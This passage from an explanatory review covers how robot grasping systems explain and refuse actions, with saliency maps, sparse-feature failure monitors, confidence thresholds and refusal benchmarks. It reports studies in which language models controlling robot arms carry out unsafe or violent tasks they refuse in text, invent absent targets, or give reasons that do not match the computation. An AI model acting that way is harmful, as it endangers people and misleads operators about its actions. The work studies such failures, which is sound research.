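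The averaging in step 3 can also mark a region that has no influence. Suppose a feature map with 100 positions responds to red, with a value of 1 at the object, 1 at a ball and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the joint depends only on the value at the object, with a gradient of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The weight is then 0.01, and the saliency map has the value 0.01 at both the object and the ball, even though changing the ball slightly would not move the joint. This can happen in NICO's network because the layers after the convolutions can treat each position differently.

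### The red ball

Kerzel and colleagues made four datasets of 400 synthetic images to find out how clutter affects the joint network. In one dataset, the table holds only the red and blue object that the arm should grasp. In each of the others, there is also a small ball in one colour. They trained the network five times on each dataset and measured the mean squared error of the joint values, which they had scaled to run from 0 to 1:

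| Ball in the images | Mean squared error | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Green | 0.073 | 0.00004 |
| Grey | 0.085 | 0.0003 |
| Red | 0.098 | 0.006 |

The network is off by about 19% of a joint's range without a ball and 31% with a red one, based on the square roots of these errors. Kerzel and colleagues conclude that the more a ball resembles the object, the more it increases the error.

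Another possibility is that the ball kept the network from learning the task at all, rather than distracting it from a task it had learned. If the correct joint values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a network that ignored the image and always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.083. The errors with a grey or red ball are no lower. With the green and grey balls, all five runs also ended with almost the same error, as they would if every network had learned to output the average arm position. The paper doesn't compare its results with a constant guess.

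The saliency map that highlighted a red ball comes from the best network trained without the ball. That network had no clutter in its training images, so it couldn't learn to ignore it. The error of 0.098 belongs to other networks, which were trained on images with the ball. The paper doesn't report the first network's error on such images, so how much the ball disturbed it is unknown. A direct test would be to remove the ball from the picture and compute the joint value again.

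### Concepts as a safety check

A robot that hands tools to people should not offer them the blade of a knife. In *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this using a network's internal features. Their system controls a collaborative robot, an arm that works beside people without a fence. A detector finds tools on a workbench and passes a cropped colour and depth image of each tool to a grasp network. For every pixel, this network estimates the quality of a grasp, its angle and how wide the gripper should open.

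The researchers added a concept layer to the grasp network, not to the detector. During development, they correlated each feature in this layer with eight types of tool. A feature active for scissors but not for hammers, for example, would correlate with scissors. Their heatmap of these correlations shows similar patterns for pliers, scissors and wrenches, which have similar symmetries. Files, knives and screwdrivers also share a pattern. Most of the correlation is computed in advance, so the robot has little left to compute while it works.

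The paper describes the acceptance rule only in words. The method filters out some grip positions and allows the handover based on whether a certain concept is present or absent. It also uses the concepts to rotate the grip into a safer position. But the paper doesn't specify how active a feature must be or which concept each tool requires.

The arm picked up the tool in 57 of 70 attempts (81.4%), excluding failures caused by the detector. The original grasp network reached 81% on objects with complex shapes, so the concept layer doesn't seem to have harmed grasping, although the two tests used different objects. The researchers didn't measure whether the layer made handovers safer, which would require counting how many dangerous grips the rule rejected and how many it let through.

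Features inside the network may not supply the reasons for a robot's decisions. A feature that correlates with knives may respond to the blade, the handle or a long, thin outline, and only a response to the blade would help the robot keep it away from a person. The detector sometimes confuses knives with files, and the two also have similar patterns in the concept layer. Farhad and colleagues write that this confusion does not affect grasping, because the network proposes a grip either way. But it could matter a great deal for a safe handover.

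### Splitting a policy's activity into sparse features

Correlating a network's features with objects works poorly if each feature mixes several things, as is common in large networks. A vision-language-action model divides its input into tokens, such as image patches and words of the instruction, and uses other tokens for parts of the coming movement. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation. In OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model represents more than 4,096 quantities, so it spreads each one over many numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning.

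Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a sparse autoencoder to separate these quantities. It is a small network, trained after the policy, that rewrites an activation *x* as a longer list in which nearly all the numbers are zero. For OpenVLA, the new list has 16,384 numbers, one for each feature, and only 40 to 50 are above zero at a time. The encoder computes the list *f*, and the decoder uses it to rebuild the activation:

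f(x) = ReLU( W·x + b )

x̂ = c + Σ aᵢ·uᵢ

*W*, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and uᵢ is the direction in the original activation that belongs to feature *i*. The feature's strength aᵢ is its entry in *f* multiplied by a learned scale. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so a higher λ leaves fewer features active. This stage involves no labelling.

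Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND, encodes every token separately. Swann and colleagues had earlier averaged all the tokens of a camera frame into one list, and found that most features responded only to a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on how the method is set up. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report supporting evidence from one model, Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅. When they replaced its activations with reconstructions, the model succeeded in 81% of simulated attempts with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference.

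### How a feature gets its name

Before looking at any activations, Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts. Some describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. On the real robot, labels come from the camera, the arm's joints and sensors in the hand.

A feature gets a concept as its name if it passes three tests:

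- **Precision:** the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is on.
- **Recall:** the feature is on at least 5% of the time when the concept is true.
- **Frequency:** the feature has been on at least 50 times.

If several concepts pass, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The researchers also try stricter thresholds for counting the feature as "on", up to 30% of its highest recorded strength. They then repeat the tests on episodes not used to choose the name. The feature must be on in at least five of these episodes, with no more than half of its activity in any one.

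For OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features for decisions and 13 to 28 for states kept their names in each group of tasks. The same rule produced no names that held when applied to individual neurons or to an untrained copy of the model. For π₀.₅ in simulation, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, while the raw activation numbers covered 13 to 16.

Because the requirement for recall is low, a feature named "bowl grasped" may be off for up to 95% of the time that the bowl is in the gripper. Several features can share a name, which helps to fill the gaps. But when all of them are off, MIND reports that the policy did not represent the concept, and this may be wrong. On the real robot, simple classifiers trained on the activations could detect every concept, including those with no named feature.

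### The alarm and the note

MIND records five numbers for every named feature: whether it is on, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16. The score *s* is the sum of all these numbers *z*, each multiplied by a learned weight *w*. The researchers fit the weights to frames from successful episodes and to frames from failed episodes after things had started to go wrong. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. They set the threshold so that about 5% of successful training episodes would trigger the alarm.

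Since the score is a sum, it can be split exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ·(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

The bars denote averages over successful episodes. A feature contributes a lot if its activity is unusual and its weight is large. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept and lists the largest.

In one simulated episode, OpenVLA failed to pick up a black bowl. The alarm went off 32 steps after the simulator marked the start of the failure. Features that are normally always on but were now off made up 32% of the evidence, the decision to close the gripper 30%, and a forward movement 13%. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turned the record into a short note stating that the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times". The language model receives only text from MIND, not the camera image, and its instructions forbid it to mention other concepts.

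This exact split doesn't apply to every version of the alarm. The π₀.₅ simulation results come from a decision-tree monitor, and some of the best OpenVLA results come from a version that uses the highest of three scores, one of which comes from a tree.

### How well the alarm works

Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on three models in simulation and on one real robot. OpenVLA performed tasks from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. LingBot-VLA lifted a pot or pressed a bell. For π₀.₅, the researchers moved and turned the objects in four LIBERO tasks until 30% of attempts failed. A real arm running π₀.₅ placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stacked cups.

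The table shows how well the score separated failures from successes. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison monitor uses the full activation, without named features. Brackets show the share of successful attempts with a false alarm.

| Task | Named features | Full activation |
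|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π₀.₅, real robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π₀.₅, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The monitor performed almost as well when limited to named features, so readable inputs need not make detection much worse. For the pot, the researchers scored only the opening frames, and most failures came later.

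On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than guessing. The tests included only 19 attempts with the stove and 22 with the cups, and the operator stopped a failing arm about two seconds after things went wrong. A variant that averages three scores reached 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successes. It was the best of several variants designed in advance, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

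MIND mostly detects failures that are already under way. The typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began for π₀.₅ in simulation, and 17 to 28 steps after for OpenVLA. An alarm that goes off once an attempt has outlasted 95% of successful ones took much longer, at 49 to 158 steps.

The notes were less reliable than the alarm. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, the movement and similar points matched MIND's record. But the language model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a fixed rule applied to the same record was right in 16. On the real stove task, the language model was right in 3 of 8 cases, often confusing a lid the hand never grasped with a lid it failed to place. It called only one or two of eight successful cup attempts normal. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors in simulation to missing concepts, since the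 record doesn't cover all the stages that distinguish one failure from another.

### Do the named features cause the failure?

A feature that is on during failures may be a cause, a consequence or a side effect. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether some features influence movement by clamping them (holding a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the simulated robot runs). In 12 of 14 tests on OpenVLA, each for one direction of movement, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or adding random vectors of the same size raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. In the other two tests, both for moving down, the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%.

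For π₀.₅, the effect was reversed. Clamping the feature named for moving along the positive x-axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Classifiers trained on labelled examples pointed the same way as the features, so the researchers attribute the reversal to how π₀.₅ encodes its decisions. They argue that the name still identifies the right quantity. But a note giving this feature as the cause of the movement would mislead an operator, because strengthening the feature makes the movement less frequent.

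These tests show that a feature can change a movement, not that it caused a particular failure. None of the 14 tests concerned closing the gripper, the main decision named in the note about the black bowl. Ahmed and colleagues also haven't yet clamped features on the real robot.

One could switch off the "gripper closing next" feature during a failed attempt and see whether the arm then reaches the bowl. Two other studies suggest the result would be hard to interpret. In simulation, Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. This fits the idea that several features carry the same information, so another could take over when one is removed.

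Removing a single feature can also make the robot fail at almost everything. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) switched off individual features in the part of π₀.₅ that generates movements. They had selected features that were highly active or changed at key moments. Success fell from 96% to between 0 and 15%, and the drop was nearly the same on tasks for which they had not selected the feature. Switching off random features usually had much less effect. A feature that the arm needs for every task is not a specific reason for one failed grasp.

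An autoencoder's reconstruction can leave out something the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activation in OpenVLA's layer 16 with a reconstruction that preserved 99.9% of the variance, the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. Replacing the activation in the layer closest to the output lowered the rate to 35%. Jin and colleagues explain that OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can select the wrong step. π₀.₅, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95%. MIND only reads the activations, so it doesn't change the robot's behavior, but the cause of a failure could lie in the part that its features don't capture.

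It is also uncertain what a named feature tracks. One that is active near a bowl might track the bowl or the place where bowls stood in training. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π₀.₅ on a real arm and replayed them in a later attempt, after moving the object by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, but went to the object without the replay, so some of the activations must encode a place on the table. MIND's feature names for π₀.₅ have passed a partial test of this in simulation, where they still held when the researchers moved objects by up to about 12 cm.

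### What an operator could do with each explanation

Suppose an arm closes its gripper just short of a mug with a peach beside it. A saliency map might highlight both. The operator has to realise that the peach shouldn't matter, and Kerzel and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to look for bright areas outside the target object. The operator can then remove the peach and let the arm try again, which also tests the explanation.

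An operator might read in MIND's note that the policy decided to close the gripper before it represented the mug as near. The note is much easier to read than a coloured picture, but it describes only the policy's internal features, so the operator can't tell from it whether to move the mug, the peach or the lamp. An engineer could do more with it, for example by collecting more training examples of the last few centimetres before a grasp. Even an engineer would find it hard to interpret the features that had stopped activating, although they were the largest part of the evidence in the black bowl case.

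Farhad and colleagues' system does not give the operator an explanation, but it could report that it rejected a grip because a certain feature was active. Like NICO's sentences about detector confidence, this report would be faithful to the decision, because a rule uses the feature to decide. It would be readable only if someone had established that the feature responds to blades. MIND's naming tests would be one way to establish this, if someone labels the blades.

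None of the three robot projects reports testing these explanations with operators. Selvaraju and colleagues tested a sharper version of their maps with untrained people, who could use it to tell a stronger image classifier from a weaker one even when both gave the same answer. An operator instead has to work out why one network failed on one grasp.

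## When does a robot refuse, and can it name the real cause?

An operator whose robot has declined a grasp needs to know what to change before asking again. Moving a bowl, rewording the request and fitting a wider gripper solve different problems, so the right remedy depends on what stopped the arm. The table shows what a robot could faithfully report about a mug under four mechanisms, with invented numbers:

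| What stops the arm | A faithful reason |
|---|---|
| The best grasp has a Q-value below a fixed level | "Not yet. My best grasp on the mug has a value of 1.2, and I need 1.8." |
| The network's confidence is below a fixed level | "My confidence in this movement is 0.46, and I need 0.5." |
| A measurement fails an explicit check | "The mug is 80 mm wide, and my gripper opens 45 mm." |
| A network has learned to reject some instructions | "My network classified this request as one I can't carry out." |

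Only the sentence with the two widths tells the operator what to change.

### "Not yet"

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient learning of goal-oriented push-grasping synergy in clutter*, describe a robot that has to pick one particular object out of clutter and postpones the grasp until its value is high enough. Like the table-clearing robot by Zeng and colleagues, it has one network that computes Q-values for grasps and another for pushes. If the highest grasp value within the object's outline exceeds 1.8, the arm grasps. Otherwise, it makes the push with the highest value, and the software checks the grasp values again.

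The reward for a grasp is 1 if the arm picks up the right object and 0 otherwise, but a value of 1.8 can't be a chance of success because it is above 1. If Xu and colleagues kept the earlier robot's discount factor of 0.5, which allows values of up to 2, 1.8 is near the top of the scale. They chose a threshold that the values of successful grasps stayed above once training had settled.

A faithful "not yet" therefore means that the best grasp still scores lower than grasps that have worked. "The bowl is in the way" would be more useful, but the rule doesn't refer to the bowl, and the mug's position or colour might also have lowered the score. The software could test the bowl's effect by comparing the score before and after a push. If the score rose from 1.2 to 1.9 when the bowl moved away, the bowl was probably the cause.

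"Not yet" also suggests that the grasp will happen eventually. If the mug is completely hidden, its outline is empty and no grasp can pass the threshold, so the robot should report that it can't see the mug. A robot can also give a false reason for grasping. In one stage of training, Xu and colleagues allowed at most five pushes before a final grasp. A robot that kept this limit might grasp because it had run out of pushes, in which case "the mug is ready now" would be false.

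Even a value above 1.8 doesn't prove the mug has become easier to grasp. The push network is rewarded for raising the grasp network's score, so it could learn pushes that exploit errors in that score. To limit this, the researchers rewarded a push only if it also cleared space around the object. They then trained the two networks in turn on crowded scenes, because the grasp network had first learned on scattered objects.

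### What a stricter threshold costs

A robot with a confidence threshold usually stops instead of pushing, so a mistaken refusal costs a grasp that would have worked. Two numbers describe the trade-off. Coverage is the share of attempts that the robot carries out, and selective accuracy is the share of those attempts that succeed. For *N* attempts with confidences cᵢ and a threshold τ:

coverage = (attempts with cᵢ ≥ τ) / N

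selective accuracy = (successes with cᵢ ≥ τ) / (attempts with cᵢ ≥ τ)

Suppose engineers switch the threshold off for ten attempts to see how each one ends:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

They can then work out what different thresholds would have done:

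| Threshold | Carried out | Successes | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents the failure at 0.60 but also refuses the good grasps at 0.65 and 0.55. The failure at 0.80 still happens. If each success adds 1 point and each failure subtracts *b* points, the lower threshold scores 6 − 2*b* and the higher one 4 − *b*. The higher threshold is better only if one failure outweighs two successes, which might be true for wine glasses but not for sponges.

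At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the robot refuses five grasps, two of which would have worked. The explanation "My confidence was below 0.7" is true for all five refusals, but "I would have dropped it" is false for two.

### What the confidence refers to

Zollo and Zemel examined four vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven tokens, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. For each token, the network gives a probability to each of 256 options and picks the most likely one. The researchers averaged the seven highest probabilities:

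c = (1/7)·Σ max p

They treated this average as the model's confidence that the whole task would succeed, although the model had learned to predict only the next movement.

Zollo and Zemel measured how well this works with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The method sorts attempts by confidence, divides them into equal groups, and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its success rate. With two groups of five, the ten attempts above have gaps of 0.05 (0.85 against 0.80) and 0.10 (0.50 against 0.40), so the ECE is 0.075. Zollo and Zemel used 12 groups and also reported the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The example has a Brier score of 0.167. Lower is better for both measures.

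A low ECE is not enough for a useful threshold. A robot that gave all ten attempts a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of 0, because six of them succeed, but no threshold could separate its good grasps from its bad ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24. In general, always reporting the success rate *p* gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). The last column shows this value for some of the models, for confidences computed before the first movement:

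| Model and task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, "10" | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The researchers tested 22 combinations of model and task group, including compressed versions of OpenVLA. In all 22, the model's Brier score was worse than p(1 − p). The confidences may still rank attempts usefully, but a fixed threshold would behave very differently across models. Only 4% of NORA's attempts at the Object tasks failed, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210. The rest is underconfidence, so a high threshold would refuse many attempts that would have succeeded. OpenVLA's error on the "10" tasks, such as putting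 two items in a basket, is probably overconfidence, so the same threshold could allow many attempts that fail.

In six tests with OpenVLA, the calibration of the model's confidence improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason for the late decline is that a network can still assign high confidence to its next movement after an irreversible failure, such as tipping a bottle onto its side.

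The instruction's wording also affects the robot's confidence and movement. When Zollo and Zemel averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial tasks fell from 0.088 to 0.053. A reworded instruction produced exactly the same first hand motion in only 10 to 43% of cases, depending on the task group. If the confidence is close to the threshold, an operator who says "grab" instead of "pick up" might get a different answer, and the robot would have no way to identify the verb as the cause.

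The software could give a more specific reason because the confidence is an average of seven probabilities. Suppose six of them are 0.95 and the one for turning the wrist is 0.25. The average is 0.85, and the software could report that the wrist rotation lowered it. This would be faithful to the calculation, but the operator still wouldn't know what made the rotation uncertain.

### Stopping in the least confident tenth

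Because confidence changes during a task, Zollo and Zemel also tried a threshold that varies by stage. They set it at each stage's 10% quantile, the confidence value that a tenth of all trials fall below. Under this rule, the robot should stop if its confidence is below the threshold and its hand is within a few inches of an object or already touching one. They applied the rule manually to recorded trials in which a simulated arm puts a wine bottle on a rack.

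In one trial, the arm knocked over the bottle. The confidence had dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, so the rule would have stopped the arm before it reached the bottle. In a second trial, which succeeded, the confidence started below the threshold, but the rule would have let the arm continue because the hand was not yet near anything. The rule would have wrongly stopped a third trial, in which the confidence dipped below the threshold while the arm was grasping the bottle, but the arm still completed the task.

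A faithful reason for such a stop would be "my confidence is among the lowest tenth for this stage". That would not justify "I will probably fail", because a tenth of trials fall below the threshold at any given stage, whether the robot fails often or never. OpenVLA failed in 24% of attempts in this task group, so a check at a single stage, which flags only a tenth of trials, could not have caught all the failures.

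A working robot would also have to estimate which stage it had reached. The researchers calculated the stage from each trial's total length, which is known only after the trial ends. They present the rule as a proof of concept.

### Refusals that come with a measurement

A robot can avoid the question of what a score means by checking physical quantities. Kallakuri (2026), in *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, describes a system that starts from a phone recording of a person moving an object. It works out whether a particular robot could move the object along the same path. The system uses geometry and simulation rather than a learned policy. Before it computes any motion, it runs a series of checks, and the first one to fail produces a refusal. A certificate records what the software measured and which limit the measurement missed:

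| Reason for refusing | What the software measures | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The object isn't rigid | Frames in which the object keeps its shape | There are too few |
| The hand can't close | Joints that close the hand | The robot's description lists none |
| There is no possible grasp | Pairs of contact points that would hold without slipping | None pass, and the certificate names the test that removed the last ones |
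| The object is too wide | The narrowest grip and the gripper's opening | Every grip is wider than the opening |
| The object would hit the arm | How far the object would overlap with other parts of the arm | More than 5 mm for every grip |
| The robot has nowhere to stand | Space around a wheeled base | The base would collide everywhere |
| The path is out of reach | The share of the path that the arm can follow | Zero from every position |

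If the narrowest grip on a mug is 80 mm and the gripper opens 45 mm, the robot can report both numbers. The explanation is faithful because the software refused after comparing exactly these widths. It also tells the operator that a wide enough gripper would pass this check, although the mug might then be beyond the arm's reach. The mug's width comes from a reconstructed 3D model, and the software has to guess the parts the camera didn't see.

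Kallakuri, whose company built the system, tested 157 combinations of robot and recording, and the system refused 22. The checks would have refused another 13, but these ran before the checks were in force, and all 13 failed. This supports the checks, but 8 of the 13 would have been refused because the hand had no closing joint, which leaves little chance of a successful grasp.

Half of the 22 refusals involved one humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand. Its published description models the hand as a single rigid piece, so the software found no closing joint. If the robot said "My hand can't close," it would be faithful to the computation but might be wrong about the hand. Saying "My description file lists no closing joint" would be accurate and would lead an engineer to correct the file. In three of the cases that ran anyway, the description lacked a value for the gripper's opening. The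 software also treats this as having no closing joint, so the certificate gives a mechanical reason when the real cause is missing data.

With these checks, the robot refuses only what geometry can rule out in advance. Of the 131 combinations that the system attempted, 82 failed, about half of them because of collisions. Kallakuri also calculated the effect of wider rules. Of the 112 attempts with enough stored data, the widest rule would have refused 54, preventing 32 failures but also 22 successes. It would have cut coverage roughly in half while raising selective accuracy, the success rate among the remaining attempts, only from 44% to 47%.

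### Learning to reject an instruction

Engineers can't write a check for every unsuitable request, so some researchers train the network itself to reject them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, built a dataset of 14,412 defective instructions for a simulated table. The defects are of six kinds:

- a colour or texture that nothing on the table has
- a shape or size that nothing on the table has
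- an object that isn't there
- a motion that the arm can't perform
- a safety risk
- a request that has nothing to do with the scene

For the first four kinds, software changed a word in a valid instruction, for example by replacing a block's colour with one that wasn't on the table. A language model wrote the instructions for the other two kinds.

In RationalVLA, a vision-language model writes a short reply that ends in one of two markers. The marker for acting carries numbers that guide a second network, which moves the arm. The marker for rejecting becomes a list of zeros, which stops the arm.

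In the training data, the reply to a defective instruction is an apology followed by the instruction itself, with no reason given. Tests on a real arm included a request for a watermelon that wasn't there and a request for a watermelon beyond the arm's reach. A reply in the trained form would be the same for both, so the operator couldn't tell whether to fetch a watermelon or move the one already there closer.

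The network could learn to give more specific replies, such as adding "there is no orange block", because the software that swaps the words can record which word it changed. But this added sentence would be another learned output, and it might name the wrong defect even when the rejection was correct.

Song and colleagues measured rejection indirectly. They gave each system a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording, and counted how many it completed before the first failure. A robot that acts on the defective instruction may move a block that it needs later. The table compares this with a test that had no defective instruction:

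| System | Tasks completed without a defective instruction | Tasks completed after one |
|---|---|---|
| Arm policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Same policy with GPT-4o as a filter | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA completed the most tasks in both tests. But the defective instruction reduced the number of tasks it completed by 0.22, compared with 0.12 for the policy with the filter, so its lead comes mainly from a better understanding of unfamiliar wording. Results were similar on the real arm, where RationalVLA completed 80% of sequences that began with a defective instruction and the filtered policy completed 8.3%. On single tasks with valid instructions, they completed 85% and 16.7%, respectively.

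### How often models decline when they should

Models without special training for rejection seldom decline. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models that can plan a robot's actions. Each model received a photograph and an instruction and wrote what it would do, but no robot carried out the plans. The 6,069 instructions were harmless, but each had a defect that should have made the model abstain, meaning decline or ask a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, in 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, abstained in 16.5%.

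The averages in this table are calculated from the published counts:

| Defect | Instructions | Average abstention rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | 1,250 | 41.3% | 10.4–75.2% |
| The request depends on personal taste | 242 | 25.0% | 5.0–60.3% |
| The requirements contradict each other | 837 | 23.7% | 5.4–36.3% |
| The robot lacks the necessary sense or ability | 1,067 | 17.9% | 7.2–44.8% |
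| The request doesn't specify the object or place | 1,246 | 12.0% | 1.8–23.7% |
| The requested state already exists | 957 | 11.6% | 3.6–28.5% |
| The action is physically impossible | 50 | 9.3% | 2.0–26.0% |
| Several objects fit the description | 420 | 2.6% | 0.0–6.0% |

The low rate for the last defect isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a mug when there are three may be happy with any of them. A plan that relies on something the model made up is harder to defend. GPT-5.4 invented a target that wasn't in the picture in 430 cases, and in 188 it planned to squeeze or lift an object to find out something the robot had no sensor for. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained in 14.2% of cases without extra reasoning and in 9.8% at the highest setting.

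The models' instructions probably lowered these rates, because they called for an action-oriented answer from a robot trying to complete the task. When Yeke and colleagues added a rule about abstaining and some examples, Gemini Robotics-ER rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. But a model that declined everything would score 100%, since the benchmark contains no valid requests. The improved models might also refuse valid requests, as happened with the stricter threshold in the example with ten grasps.

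The benchmark also doesn't test whether the model gives the right reason. Another language model sorted the answers into "act" and "abstain", and its labels matched those of human judges 97.5% of the time. If the tested model declined by saying the mug was too heavy, its answer would count as correct even if there was no mug.

### Refusing in text and refusing with an arm

A language model that refuses an unsafe task in chat may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent language models on the same five unsafe tasks through different interfaces. One task is openly violent, though its target is a doll. The others look mundane but could cause an accident. The models, which are not learned grasping policies, control a two-armed robot by writing code, or by looking at camera images and choosing gripper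 positions or joint angles.

| Interface | Share of tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Text, with a user asking for instructions | 73% |
| Text, with the model planning as a robot | 84% |
| Code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, simulated robot | 19% |
| Gripper positions with a list of the objects, simulated robot | 18% |
| Joint angles, simulated robot | 19% |
| Gripper positions, real robot (six models) | 18% |
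| Joint angles, real robot (three models) | 41% |

The last figure doesn't show that joint control makes a model more careful, because the two control methods weren't tested on the same set of models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of their 201 trials on the real robot, and neither was in the joint test. Without them, the refusal rate for gripper positions on the real robot would be about 27%. The models with joint control also refused less often in simulation, at 31%.

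On three of the tasks, models that received a list of the objects refused 82% of the time when they planned in text, but never when they controlled the simulated gripper. They had the same list in both cases, so missing information can't explain the drop in refusals.

The transcripts from the real robot show several ways a model can fail to refuse. Most often, the model didn't recognise the object. The two Sol models described the doll as a bag. In other trials, the model recognised the objects but not the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the warning labels on two household chemicals in 21 of 22 trials and still went ahead in 18 of them. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and carried out the violent instruction.

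Models that refused often cited doubt about what the object was. Of 69 refusals that came before the arm moved towards the doll, 35 cited the possibility that it was a real infant, and 22 cited what the act would represent. If the doubt was the real cause, confirming that the object was a doll might remove the refusal, but an operator who had taken the refusal as a rule against violence would expect it to remain even then.

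The study is small, with one wording per task and five simulated trials per combination of model, task and robot interface. A language model labelled the simulated trials, and the labels for the real trials came from transcripts and video.

### What a refusal in words says about a refusal in action

For the models that Sun and colleagues tested, refusals in text were a poor guide to what the arm would do. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 complied every time a user asked in text for instructions about the doll. On the real robot, the four models other than the two Sol versions refused 70 of 78 doll trials with gripper control, so both Claude models must have refused most of theirs.

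A test of whether a robot will refuse a request has to use the interface that moves the arm. A simulation may be enough for a first test, since each model's refusal rate in simulation was close to its rate on the real robot.

A robot's words and movements agree more reliably when both depend on the same result. With an explicit check, the comparison that stops the arm can also supply the numbers for the robot's explanation. In RationalVLA, one network produces the apology and the stop marker in sequence, and training makes them likely to match but doesn't guarantee it. A language model that controls an arm through separate commands could write that it declines and then send a movement anyway. Engineers could add code that blocks all movement after a written refusal, but this would have prevented few of the unsafe actions in the experiment, because the models that acted usually hadn't refused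 in writing.

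## How can one test whether an explanation reflects the computation?

When a robot declines a mug because it is 80 mm wide and the gripper opens only 45 mm, an engineer can check the explanation by reading the code. The same is true of a policy made of a few rules or a small decision tree, a type that Saulières calls inherently understandable. Reading a neural network's parameters doesn't help, because no single parameter is the reason for a decision. An explanation such as "the cloth hides the handle" summarizes the network's arithmetic in human terms, and there is no reference summary to check it against.

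Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* about language models, whose true explanations can't be observed in practice. Researchers therefore test for something that should happen if an explanation is faithful. Each test can be wrong in its own way. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks, and has developed a framework for checking whether faithfulness measures are reliable.

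### Covering the pixels that a map marks

If a saliency map marks the handle as the main reason for the confidence score of 0.82 for a mug, hiding the handle should lower that score. The map would pass this simple deletion test if covering the handle lowered the score to 0.35, while covering an equally large piece of table lowered it only to 0.80.

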